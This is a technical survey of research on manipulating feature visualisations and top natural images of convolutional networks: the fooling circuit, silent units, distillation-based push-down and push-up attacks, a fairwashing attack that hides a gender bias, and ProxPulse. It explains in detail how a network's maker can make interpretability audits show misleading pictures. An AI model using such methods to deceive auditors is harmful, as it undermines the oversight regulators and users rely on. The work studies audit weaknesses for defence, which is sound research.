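# Steering the feature visualisations of convolutional networks toward chosen target images

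## What is a feature visualisation, and what does it mean to steer one?

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to make one chosen part of an image-recognition network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers treat it as a picture of what that part detects. If the image is full of feathers, for example, they conclude that the part responds to feathers. The technique dates from 2009 and is now a standard way to look inside vision networks. Since 2022, several research groups have studied a weakness in it. Someone who can alter a network can make its visualisation resemble an image of their choice, while the network still classifies photographs almost as well as before. Steering a visualisation means altering the network for this purpose, and the chosen image is called the target image.

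Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across its input. At every position, each filter produces one number, its activation, which is high where the input matches the filter's pattern. One filter's activations form a map called a channel. Later layers take the channels of earlier layers as input, so filters in early layers respond to edges and textures, and those in deeper layers respond to parts of objects. The last layers are usually fully connected, meaning that each neuron combines all the outputs of the previous layer, using learned weights, into a single number. The final layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that the field uses "unit" for both a channel and a single fully connected neuron.

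An optimiser maximises a single number, but a channel outputs a map of numbers, so the map must first be reduced to one. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2024) sums the squares of the values in the map. Whichever reduction is used, f(x) can stand for the resulting activation of a unit on an image x.

### Building the picture

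Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked which input of a given overall size drives a unit highest:

x* = argmax f(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint matters because otherwise the optimiser could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. They set ρ to the average norm of the images in their dataset. This search for the strongest input is activation maximisation. For a deep network no formula gives the answer, so they climbed towards it. They began with random pixels and computed the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up. Then they moved the image a small step in that direction:

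x ← x + η ∇f(x)

Here η is the step size. They rescaled the image to norm ρ after each step and continued until the activation stopped rising. Unlike ordinary training, this procedure changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

Gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the input that activates a unit most, or to find the same input each time. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits or tiny patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This made it fair to treat the pattern as a description of the unit, at least in networks of that size.

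On a modern classifier, plain gradient ascent produces noisy images. In *Feature Visualization*, the source of the now-standard method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show images full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the unit. They connect these patterns with adversarial examples, images with changes too small to see that make a network misclassify them. They do not claim to fully understand why the noise forms, but they suggest one likely cause. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and each step of the ascent adds some of it to the image. More recently, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) emphasise in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that natural images consist mostly of coarse structure, while the gradient has large components in fine detail, so the ascent produces images very unlike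 photographs.

Two remedies have become standard, usually used together. With the Fourier parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies, and an inverse Fourier transform turns these into pixels. Olah and colleagues scale the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy. Since low-frequency waves dominate natural images, a step of a given size in the new coordinates changes broad shapes much more than fine detail. They also transform the colour channels so that these no longer vary together. These changes affect which direction is steepest, and therefore which peak of the objective the optimiser is likely to reach, but they leave the objective and the location of its peaks unchanged.

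The other remedy, transformation robustness, shifts, scales or rotates the image at random before each step. A pattern then survives only if it excites the unit in slightly different positions too, and fine noise mostly fails that test. In their own runs Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps, each with a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels. If z stands for the wave strengths, F⁻¹ for the inverse Fourier transform and τ for a fresh random transformation, the update becomes

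z ← z + η ∇f(τ(F⁻¹(z)))

with the gradient now taken with respect to z.

The finished picture therefore depends on the starting point, the coordinates and the transformations as well as the unit. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, object to such aids because they make it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the person's idea of a good-looking image. The dependence also creates a way to steer the picture, because someone who knows roughly where the climb starts and how it proceeds can reshape f along the way. The method of Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, is based on this idea.

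### Synthetic images, photographs and audits

A simpler way to find out what excites a unit is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activations, called the unit's top natural images. Erhan and colleagues considered this method first, but saw that it was unclear how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one matters. Olah and colleagues add that a photograph contains much besides what excites the unit, whereas optimisation tends to separate the cause from what merely accompanies it.

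Photographs have the advantage of being more varied than a single optimised image. For one unit of the GoogLeNet network, a single optimised image appeared to show the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images optimised to differ from one another and compared them with photographs from the dataset. They found that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

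People use both kinds of image for similar purposes. Bareeva and colleagues list writing short text descriptions of units, searching for neurons linked to undesirable behaviour, and detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a network's output. Geirhos and colleagues add neuroscience and debugging, and cite proposals to use feature visualisation for auditing, where an auditor inspects a network that someone else trained. Auditors can also use top natural images. Nanfack and colleagues imagine a regulator who has no labels for the bias in question, but who looks through the images that activate a unit most and notices that the unit favours one group of people.

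### Changing the network behind the picture

An audit gives the network's maker a motive to interfere with it. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) examines this problem for saliency maps, heat maps that mark which parts of an input mattered for the network's answer. In its example, a developer finds that an income predictor relies on race. Repairing the predictor would take effort, so the developer adjusts it until the map no longer shows the reliance. The regulator, who has neither the original network nor the training data, sees good accuracy and a map that shows no reliance on race.

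To produce such a network they fine-tuned an existing one, meaning that they trained it further, on the objective

L(w) = L_C(w) + λ L_F(w)

where w stands for the weights, L_C is the ordinary classification loss, L_F is a penalty that falls as the heat maps approach the ones the developer wants, and λ sets the balance. They tried this on three networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could make the maps highlight the frame of every image whatever it contained, or mark a fire engine as the evidence for "elephant". Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, fell by about 2%, and top-5 accuracy by about 1%. The false maps appeared across the whole validation set, and a network altered against one saliency method often misled others as well.

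Fine-tuning attacks on feature visualisation also combine two losses. A manipulation loss moves the visualisation toward the target, and a preservation loss keeps the network's outputs or activations close to what they were before. The approach does not carry over automatically from saliency maps, because a saliency map typically takes one backward pass, so training can directly reduce its distance from the desired map. A synthetic visualisation is the result of hundreds or thousands of optimisation steps from a random start, and the person altering the network does not run those steps.

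*Adversarial Attacks on Feature Visualization Methods* (Marty, Belilovsky and Eickenberg, 2022), a paper from a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety, introduced an optimisation framework for modifying the feature visualisations of convolutional networks. It assumes an adversary who manipulates a model to deceive whoever interprets it. Marty, Belilovsky and Eickenberg later co-wrote the paper by Nanfack and colleagues, whose fine-tuning mainly targets the natural images that most strongly activate a unit. Geirhos and colleagues add a "fooling circuit" of extra units to the network. They call their method the first of its kind for feature visualisation and do not cite the workshop paper.

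Papers on this subject make broadly the same assumptions about what an attacker can do, known as the threat model. In Geirhos and colleagues' version, the attacker may change anything in the network but has no control over the visualisation procedure, including its settings and random starting point. The attacker may still know some details of the procedure. For example, Bareeva and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of starting images, but not which one will be drawn. The altered network must also classify nearly as well as before, since an accuracy test would otherwise expose the change.

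Geirhos and colleagues mention a start-up that wants to hide something from an outside audit, but they concede that this scenario may rarely be plausible. They are mainly interested in a proof of concept. If someone can build a network whose visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, then a visualisation alone cannot establish that behaviour, whether or not anyone has tampered with the network.

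Other methods steer a visualisation without changing the network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues worked with adversarially trained networks, which learn to classify images correctly even after a worst-case small change to each one. They began the ascent from an ordinary photograph and stopped it as soon as the chosen feature exceeded every other component of the network's internal representation. The photograph kept its content and gained, for instance, stripes. They presented this as a useful form of image editing, and Nanfack and colleagues later cited it as evidence that people can manipulate synthetic visualisations in a targeted way. Both descriptions are fair, but the method requires control of the starting image and the stopping time. Under the threat model the attacker controls neither, so the method can't mislead an auditor who runs the visualisation procedure independently.

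*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) attacks the auditor's example images, which some interpretability methods need to define a concept such as "striped". One of these methods, faceted feature visualisation, uses the examples to pull the optimised picture toward the concept. Brown and Kvinge changed each pixel of the examples by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, so that the network represented each example internally much like a set of unrelated images. In the cases they show, the visualisations then no longer looked like the concept.

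They measured the effect with a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which grows as two sets of images become less alike. The distance between two clean runs with different examples was 0.26, while the attacked run was 1.39 from one and 1.34 from the other. To their knowledge, this was the first adversarial attack on feature visualisation. It does not affect the ordinary method, which uses no examples, but it means that a visualisation can be misleading even when the network has not been altered.

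### What "unreliable" means

Geirhos and colleagues give a definition that later discussions of steering can lean on, though it needs some care. In words, a visualisation method is unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They then offer a formal version. Write m(u) for the picture that the method m gives for unit u, and u ~ v for "u and v behave alike". The method is unreliable if there are units u and v such that

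m(u) = m(v) and not u ~ v

This is a different condition. It describes two units that behave differently and share a picture. A faithful translation of the words would be

m(u) ≠ m(v) and u ~ v

which describes two units that behave alike and have different pictures.

Neither condition implies the other. A method that returns the same grey square for every unit passes the verbal test, because nobody can change the square, but it is unreliable by the formula, because units that compute different things get the same image. A method that prints every weight on which a unit depends is reliable by the formula, since units with identical printouts compute the same thing. It fails the verbal test because one can often rewrite the weights, and so change the printout, without affecting behaviour.

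Steering is a failure in the verbal sense because the original unit and the altered one behave alike but have different visualisations. It is also a failure in the formula's sense if the target is another unit's visualisation. This happens in the main example of Geirhos and colleagues, where a unit responds to feathers in photographs but has the visualisation of a doughnut unit.

The distinction matters to an auditor because the network's maker may have chosen the picture if the method fails the verbal test. When a method fails by the formula, even a picture that nobody has manipulated doesn't establish what the unit does. The mathematical results in the same paper concern this second problem.

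### Measuring pictures and behaviour

In practice, the visualisation almost never matches the target exactly, and fine-tuning almost always changes the unit's behaviour at least slightly. Experiments therefore need one set of measures for how close the visualisation comes to the target and another for how much of the unit's original behaviour remains.

Much of the work compares pictures using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space of vectors, where items with related content lie close together. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors a and b, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and a higher value means closer content. Bareeva and colleagues compare the steered visualisation with the target image and with a text description of the target, and count high similarity as success. They also check that it has low similarity to a description of what the unit really detects.

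LPIPS measures the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from two images, so a lower score means the images are more alike. Researchers use it to estimate how similar the images look to a person. LPIPS can disagree with the content score. For example, a picture with a dog's eyes and fur scattered in the wrong places may score well on content but look little like the target photograph.

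The crudest check of behaviour is the accuracy of the whole network, which gives little information about a single unit among hundreds. AUROC measures one unit. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the unit's class activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image of any other class, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Computing it requires knowing which class the unit represents, which is straightforward in the output layer, where Bareeva and colleagues test classifiers, but much less so in the middle of a network.

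Kendall's τ needs no labels. One ranks a large set of images by a unit's activation before the alteration and again after it, and looks at every pair of images. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the ranking is unchanged, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the ranking is completely reversed. Some drift is normal even without an attack. When Nanfack and colleagues simply fine-tuned AlexNet, τ averaged 0.969 for the channels of its fifth convolutional layer.

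τ can stay high even when the strongest images change rank, because few of the pairs include them. If the ten strongest of 10,000 images dropped to the bottom and the others kept their order, τ would still be about 0.996, but an auditor looking at the unit's top ten natural images would see ten different photographs.

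## How can added units make a visualisation show any image?

Someone who can change a network's architecture can add units that behave differently on photographs than on the images an optimiser produces. Geirhos and colleagues built two such additions, a fooling circuit and a set of "silent units". Both depend on synthetic visualisations being very unlike photographs. The fooling circuit uses the difference in appearance, and silent units use the difference in how strongly the two kinds of image activate a unit.

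### The fooling circuit

The circuit has six units, labelled A to F. F is the original unit, whose behaviour on photographs the attacker wants to keep. D is a unit with the visualisation that the attacker wants an auditor to see. E classifies the input image, outputting 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. B and C are gates that pass on or block the activations of D and F. A adds the outputs of the two gates and takes F's place in the network, so the auditor visualises A.

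Both gates apply a ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. With k standing for a large constant, the wiring is

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. In a real network, D and F would vary from image to image, but keeping them fixed makes the effect of the gates easier to follow.

| Unit | Photograph (E = 1) | Synthetic image (E = 0) |
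|---|---|---|
| B | max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 | max(0, 3 − 0) = 3 |
| C | max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8 | max(0, 8 + 0 − 100) = 0 |
| A | 0 + 8 = 8 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

A therefore outputs F's value on a photograph and D's value on a synthetic image.

The constant k must be larger than any activation that a closed gate has to block. With k = 5, gate C would let through 3 of F's activation of 8 on the synthetic image, and A would output 6. E also has to output exactly 0 or 1, because k magnifies any deviation. With k = 100 and E = 0.95 on a photograph, A would output 3 instead of 8. Since a ReLU never returns a negative number, A can match F only where F is zero or above.

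An auditor's optimiser follows gradients, so the circuit must also produce the right gradient. It does as long as E stays at 0 throughout the ascent, because A then equals D wherever D is positive, and the two have the same gradient with respect to the pixels. The optimiser therefore takes the same steps it would have taken on D and ends with D's picture. Gate B is closed for photographs, so D doesn't affect the network's outputs on them, and the attacker can choose D freely.

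### Recognising a synthetic image

The construction depends on E recognising every image the optimiser passes through as synthetic, from the noise it usually starts with to the many half-finished images that follow. If E output 1 for any of them, the optimiser would start maximising F instead.

For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues took their training images from the whole course of the optimisation. They ran the visualisation procedure 35 times for each of the 1,000 output units of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) and kept 15 images from each run, which gave 525,000 synthetic images. They trained a classifier on 90% of these and the roughly 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet training set, and kept the other 10% of the synthetic images for testing. The test images came from different units than the training images, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising the visualisations of particular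 units.

The classifier is small, with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each and one output. It correctly classified 99.49% of the held-out test set (99.66% of photographs and 99.31% of synthetic images). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not need to train one, since an existing network may already contain a unit that separates the two kinds of image.

The attacker does not control the auditor's settings, so it matters whether E still works when they change. When all the random transformations that normally precede each step were switched off, the visualisations looked substantially different, but the classifier detected them as accurately as before. Without retraining, the same classifier also reached 99.19% on visualisations from another network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network).

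### Swapping pictures and storing new ones

The simplest choice for D is a unit that the network already has. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the entire last layer of Inception-V1, pairing every unit with the one 100 places away in the list of classes. On photographs, each output unit still gives the score for its own class, but its visualisation is that of the paired class. The attacker doesn't have to design any pictures, and each false picture is a genuine visualisation of another class, so its style doesn't look suspicious.

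To show a picture from outside the network, the authors used a single convolutional filter as large as the input image, 224 by 224 pixels. They set the filter's weights to the picture's pixel values, divided by 224² to keep the sums from becoming too large. They did this with the *Mona Lisa*, Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* and a photograph of terrier puppies.

A filter of this size fits the input in only one position, so it produces one number. If w stands for the weights and c for a constant, the activation is

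D(x) = w · x + c

and its gradient with respect to the image is just w, whatever x is. Since w is a scaled copy of the stored picture, each step of plain gradient ascent adds a faint copy of it to the image. After n steps of size η from a starting image x₀, the result is

x₀ + nηw

so the picture gradually emerges from the noise. The standard procedure is less direct, because its random transformations distort the copies as they build up, and the authors say that it recovers the stored pictures only "to some degree".

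The formula also shows that the activation has no peak at the *Mona Lisa* but keeps rising as the image moves further in the direction of w, until the pixels reach the limits of their range. This probably explains why the stored pictures in the published examples stayed similar but became oversaturated when the optimiser ran for more steps. The researchers stopped it wherever the image looked best to them, on the grounds that no principled rule exists for when to stop. The three stored pictures took 6, 32 and 6 steps, compared with 512 for the unmodified network's visualisations. An auditor who used the usual 512 steps would still recognise the painting, but the colours would be off.

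### What the fooling circuit costs

Adding the circuit reduced the top-1 accuracy of Inception-V1 on ImageNet from 69.146% to 68.744%, and its top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. These losses occur because E misclassifies some photographs as synthetic. The gates then block F and pass on D, and in the version with swapped pictures the network gives each class the score of a different one. Each fall is about 0.6% of the original figure, as one would expect if a few photographs in every thousand took the wrong path.

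An auditor might also test the network on photographs unlike those in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tried two such collections and counted how often the altered network made the same prediction as the original. The predictions matched for 9,952 of 10,000 images (99.52%) in ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and for 5,797 of 5,878 (98.62%) in NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes. E thus seems to make more mistakes on unfamiliar photographs, but still too few for an ordinary accuracy test to reveal the circuit. They compare these results with 99.49% identical predictions on the standard validation set, but in the main text 99.49% is the classifier's accuracy, so the comparison is less exact than it looks.

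### Silent units

The other construction has no classifier and relies on activation levels instead. An optimiser can choose any pixels, so it usually activates a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues add a component that outputs zero at all the activation levels photographs reach and switches on above them. They call a unit silent if it never activates on any image in the training set.

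They replaced one block of a ResNet-50. The ordinary block computes

y = ReLU(BatchNorm(Conv(x, Θ)))

where x is the output of the previous layer, Θ is the set of filters, and BatchNorm is a standard step that rescales the result. The altered block outputs

ȳ = y + Δy, with Δy = ReLU(Conv(x, Θ̄) + b)

On photographs, Δy should be 0, so that ȳ equals y and the rest of the network receives the same input as before. During visualisation, Δy should become large enough to determine the picture.

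The new filters combine the old ones with an added component:

Θ̄ = αΘ + βΔΘ⊥

The numbers α and β set the strength of each part. The symbol ⊥ means that the added component is orthogonal to the original filter: if one multiplies the corresponding weights of the two and adds up the products, the sum is zero. Because convolution is linear, the response of the combined filter is a weighted sum of two separate responses. Writing u for the response of the original filter and v for the response of the added component, this gives

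Δy = max(0, αu + βv + b)

The added component produces the false picture, since an image that raises v contains the pattern the attacker chose. Because the component is orthogonal to the original filter, this pattern can grow stronger in the layer's input without changing u. The original filter's share is needed to switch Δy on. When the optimiser starts, Δy is 0 and has no gradient, so nothing yet moves the image towards the false picture. The optimiser increases y as it would in an unaltered network, which also raises u until αu + βv overcomes the negative bias b and activates Δy.

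For example, suppose α and β are both 1 and u + v never exceeds 10 on any photograph. A bias of −10 then keeps Δy at 0 for all photographs. If the optimiser raises u to 15 while v is still near 0, Δy becomes 5. Raising v now also raises the activation, so the attacker's pattern begins to appear in the image. With a larger β, the pattern appears faster and dominates more. If the optimiser could not raise u + v above 10, Δy would stay at 0 and the auditor would see the true visualisation.

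The paper's formula for the bias needs some caution. Let M stand for the highest activation of the combined filter on natural images. The main text gives

b = −(α/β) M

The bias b has to be −M or lower to keep Δy at 0 on every photograph, and the formula guarantees this only if α is at least as large as β. If M = 10, α = 1 and β = 2, for example, b is −5, and the photograph that activates the filter most would produce a Δy of 5. Yet the authors also ask for a "sufficiently strong" orthogonal component, which would seem to favour a large β. In an appendix, they describe the bias as proportional to the natural maximum but don't give the factor. The results below suggest that the bias they used was low enough.

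### One picture for 512 units

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to a 512-unit layer picked at random from the middle of the network. They chose the added components so that every unit's visualisation would resemble that of the first. The 512 visualisations became nearly identical, although the units still compute different things on photographs. Neither top-1 nor top-5 accuracy changed, and on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO the altered network gave the same prediction as the original for every image. The fooling circuit can't preserve the network's behaviour this exactly because its classifier is sometimes wrong, whereas a silent unit adds exactly zero as long as the activation stays below the threshold.

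The authors conclude that silent units can steer visualisations to "(almost) arbitrarily chosen images". Their demonstration is narrower, because the picture they spread across the layer was one the network could already produce. A filter in the middle of a network has no direct access to pixels. It can respond to a combination of patterns that the previous layer's channels represent, but unlike the input-sized filter, it cannot store a painting pixel by pixel.

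The silent-unit method also worked on an earlier layer, on more than one layer at once, and when the optimiser started from a photograph instead of noise. The last test is useful because an auditor might well try it. The method still works there because the strength of the activation triggers silent units, not the look of the image. The paper doesn't report the same test for the fooling circuit. With that circuit, starting from a photograph would at first give E = 1, and the optimiser would increase F until the image had changed enough for E to switch to 0.

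Adversarially trained networks are harder to manipulate because the gap between their natural and synthetic activations is smaller. In the robust ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested, some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its own visualisation did, so no threshold could exclude every photograph and still let the visualisation through. They instead set the bias using the 99th percentile of natural activations rather than the maximum, which allows Δy to switch on for a few of the strongest photographs. The visualisations again became nearly identical, and top-1 accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%.

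Deliberately lowering the threshold, by setting the bias at about the 95th percentile, would make Δy active on the strongest 5% of photographs, so it could change which of them rank highest. Geirhos and colleagues say they could easily build a network this way whose top natural images misrepresent what a unit normally responds to. They did not run the experiment, but cite work by Nanfack and colleagues on that problem.

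### Can an auditor see the added parts?

Bareeva and colleagues argue that an auditor would easily notice added units. Visualising a unit already requires access to the weights, and anyone with that access can also inspect the architecture. They argue that the additions would be easiest to notice in a standard design such as Inception-V1 or ResNet-50, where anyone can compare the network with the published version. They conclude that fine-tuning the existing weights is more practical for an attacker than adding units.

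Inspecting a network's architecture and weights can reveal the added units. A second, smaller network running from the input image to the last layer is noticeable because Inception-V1 normally has none. The input-sized filter is even easier to spot, because its weights are the pixels of the picture, and displaying them as an image shows the *Mona Lisa*. Silent units are less conspicuous, since they consist of ordinary filters and biases, but the altered layer has two sets of filters where a ResNet-50 has one. The attacker can't hide this by merging the two sets, because in general a sum of two ReLUs is not a single ReLU.

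An auditor could also find the original pictures by visualising every unit, not just the outputs. The fooling circuit changes only A's visualisation, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that D and F keep their own, so the auditor would find F and see what it responds to. They still consider the circuit a problem because it means that one can't trust the visualisation of a given unit on its own. They leave building a network in which every unit's visualisation is misleading to future work.

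Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues do not dispute that the additions are visible, and in a conference poster they say openly that they change the visualisations by modifying the architecture. They offer both constructions as a proof of concept, and concede that once a particular method is known, it is easy to develop a way to detect it. To get around silent units, for instance, an auditor might raise the activation only to a chosen level instead of as high as possible, so that Δy never switches on. But an attacker who expected this could adapt, and the researchers foresee the same alternation of attacks and defences as in research on adversarial examples. They add that an interpretability method shouldn't depend on the good intentions of whoever built the network.

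This reply is convincing for the proof of concept, which requires only that such networks exist, even if an auditor would easily recognise one. The constructions are much weaker evidence that a dishonest developer could pass an audit. The developer would need an auditor who looked at the pictures but not the architecture, or perhaps a custom design with no published version for comparison.

Bareeva and colleagues expect the fooling circuit to reproduce a target image more exactly than their own method, which changes only existing weights, because the circuit has a unit dedicated to storing the image. They also call the work of Geirhos and colleagues the first viable proof of concept that visualisations can be manipulated arbitrarily, but they think it left open whether the same unreliability could be shown in a standard architecture with no added parts.

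## Can fine-tuning change what a unit appears to detect?

An attacker who fine-tunes a network changes its weights without adding parts that an auditor could notice. But each weight affects many outputs, so a change that alters what a unit appears to detect can also make the network's classifications worse. Nanfack and colleagues address this by training the network towards two goals at once.

### The two-part objective

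They look for the weights that minimise

α L_A + (1 − α) L_M

where L_A is the manipulation loss, L_M is the preservation loss, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The preservation weight is therefore 1 − α. The manipulation loss differs from attack to attack, while the preservation loss is always the same. It comes from distillation, a technique for training one network to imitate another. If the original network gives class k the probability p_k for some image, and the altered network gives it q_k, the loss for that image is the cross-entropy

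L_M = −Σ p_k log q_k

summed over all classes. It is lowest when the two networks give every class the same probability.

Distillation trains the altered network to match the original's outputs, even when they are wrong, whereas the classification loss that Heo and colleagues used rewards correct labels. If the original gives a photograph of a husky a 40% chance of being a wolf, the altered network should do the same. This suits an attacker who wants to keep the network's behaviour unchanged, including any bias.

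Distillation compares only the final outputs, so a unit in the middle of the network can change as long as later layers compensate.

### Replacing the top natural images

The attacks in this paper target a unit's top natural images. The push-down attack takes the ten training images that activate a channel most and trains the network to give them an activation of zero. If a_j(x) stands for the activation of channel j on image x, the loss is

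L_A = Σ a_j(x)

summed over the attacked channels and the ten images of each.

Nanfack and colleagues first fine-tuned AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, to change the top images of a single channel. Unrelated images replaced all of them, and accuracy fell by only 0.04%. But accuracy depends little on any one channel, since switching one off lowered it by just 0.2%. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, they report a Kendall's τ of −0.03 for the attacked channel, which means its new ranking of images was almost unrelated to the old one.

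Attacking every channel of a layer at once is harder, because switching them all off would block all information. The researchers attacked all the channels of conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer. One channel's five strongest images changed from four peacocks and a bell pepper to three green snakes, a tree frog and a police van. Another channel's strongest images changed from mostly terriers to mostly barrels. The first channel kept much of its overall image ranking (τ = 0.639), but the second kept almost none of it (τ = 0.072).

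With the push-up attack, the attacker chooses what the auditor will see. Nanfack and colleagues picked 100 photographs of goldfish as decoys and used the loss

L_A = Σ max(0, a_j(x) − a_j(d))

summed over channels j, training images x and decoys d. If a peacock activates a channel at 8 and a goldfish at 5, the pair adds 3 to the loss. Once the goldfish reaches 8, the pair adds nothing. The loss is zero only when every goldfish activates every channel at least as much as any other training image does.

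The attack did not fully achieve this, but it came close enough to mislead. In the preprint's random sample of ten conv5 channels, eight had at least one goldfish among the five images that activated them most strongly, and six of those eight had a majority of goldfish. Images that share some traits with goldfish also rose in the rankings.

AlexNet's accuracy was 56.5% after ordinary fine-tuning with no attack, 56.2% after push-down and 56.3% after push-up. The losses were small partly because the researchers, according to the preprint, halved α whenever accuracy had fallen by more than 0.5% and doubled it when the fall was below 0.1%. How much the top images changed within that limit is more informative.

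An auditor would probably use images that the attacker did not train on, so the researchers repeated the comparison on ImageNet's validation set. Goldfish images were still among the five that most strongly activated each of the ten channels they sampled. Push-down had removed all of the original top five training images, but for some channels it displaced only one or two of the top five validation images.

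The same objective can also hide a bias, in an attack that Nanfack and colleagues call fairwashing. They chose 200 neurons in AlexNet's second-to-last layer that seemed to respond to people, and trained each to have the same average activation and average squared activation for two gender groups. The neurons' top images became more balanced, but the network's decisions hardly changed. Its recognition rates for baseball players in the two groups differed by 76.92 percentage points before the attack and 73.07 after. The objective had no term for this gap, and distillation preserved it along with the rest of the network's behaviour.

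### Why early layers resist

Push-down worked better the deeper the layer. To measure the change in content, the researchers used a score based on CLIP:

CLIP-δ = (S_old − S_new) / S_other

S_old is the average similarity of a channel's original top images to one another, S_new is their average similarity to the new top images, and S_other is their average similarity to other channels' top images. A higher score means a larger change in content. The average score was 0.043 on conv1 and rose with every layer to 0.249 on conv5, compared with 0.001 for ordinary fine-tuning of conv5.

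Nanfack and colleagues suggest two reasons why early layers are harder to attack. An early layer has few or no layers before it, so the attack has fewer weights to adjust. Early channels also extract the edges, colours and textures that all later layers depend on, and the later layers can't recover this information if an attack destroys it.

The score may exaggerate the difference. The top images of a channel that responds to a diagonal edge already show many unrelated things, so replacing them with other unrelated images would barely change their content. The rankings do suggest that something changed in the first layer, where τ averaged 0.682, compared with 0.530 on conv5. But the preprint's training curves support the researchers' view, since the manipulation loss fell quickly and steadily for late layers but not for early ones.

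### Has the unit's role moved elsewhere?

An attack of this kind could succeed in an uninteresting way. If two channels simply swapped roles, each would have new top images, but an auditor who looked at the whole layer would find the same set of detectors as before. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. To check for it, they compared each channel's original top images with those of every other channel after the attack:

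CLIP-W = (highest similarity to another channel after the attack) / (highest similarity to another channel before it)

A value well above 1 would suggest that another channel had taken over the role. On conv5 the average was 0.963 after push-down and 0.962 after push-up.

Channel 193 was one of the hardest cases. After the attack, channel 163's top images were much like those channel 193 used to have. But channel 90 was already a close match for channel 193 before the attack, and channel 193's ratio was 0.991, so the resemblance was no stronger than before.

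The researchers also report a version of the ratio based on Kendall's τ, which is harder to interpret. As the preprint defines it, a network that has barely changed should score about 1, yet a network given ordinary fine-tuning scores only 0.058. The CLIP version gives 0.999 for the same network, so it is the better evidence. However, it can only detect a role that moved to one other channel. If several channels now jointly detect peacocks, none of them need resemble the old peacock detector. Nanfack and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may be imperfect and that confirming them would require inspecting every channel.

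### The synthetic visualisations hardly changed

Nanfack and colleagues also generated synthetic visualisations of the attacked channels and found them largely the same as before. This is the most important result for steering feature visualisations, although the attacks did not aim for it. The most common difference on conv5 was a slow variation in brightness or colour laid over the old pattern. One channel's synthetic visualisation still suggested cats when most of its top natural images were goldfish.

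Geirhos and colleagues had found the reverse. Their added units changed the synthetic visualisation but not the response to photographs. Each can therefore change without the other, although people use both to judge what a unit detects.

Nanfack and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images survived because the attack mainly changed the weights of the attacked layer, which comes late in the network. Another possible explanation is that synthetic images can activate a channel much more strongly than photographs do. Silent units depend on the same gap. Suppose photographs activate a channel up to 10, while a synthetic cat pattern activates it to 50. The push-up loss is zero once the goldfish photographs activate the channel more than the other photographs do, say at 11. An optimiser free to choose any pixels will still move towards the cat pattern, because that pattern reaches 50.

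The researchers say they had not tried to attack synthetic visualisations, so we can't conclude that these are the safer choice.

### ProxPulse

Some of the same researchers later tried to change both kinds of image at once. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced ProxPulse, an attack that keeps the two-part objective and the distillation loss but uses a new manipulation loss.

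The attacker picks a target image t and considers the ball of images within a small distance ρ of it. ProxPulse raises the lowest activation in this ball. This raises activations throughout the ball and makes a broader peak, which an optimiser is more likely to find and stay on than the narrow spike that might result from raising the activation of t alone.

For one channel and one target, the loss is

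max log(1 + C / a(x)), over all x with ‖x − t‖ ≤ ρ

where a(x) is the channel's activation and C is a large constant. The logarithm is largest where the activation is smallest, so the maximum picks out the weakest image in the ball. Fine-tuning then changes the weights to make that image's activation larger.

The researchers set C to a million, about a thousand times the activation of roughly 1,000 that the original synthetic images reached. This probably explains why ProxPulse can affect synthetic visualisations when push-up could not. At an activation of 1,000, the loss is still log(1,001), or about 6.9, and it falls to about 0.7 at a million. The loss therefore keeps falling as the target's activation rises well past that of every photograph and then past that of the original synthetic image.

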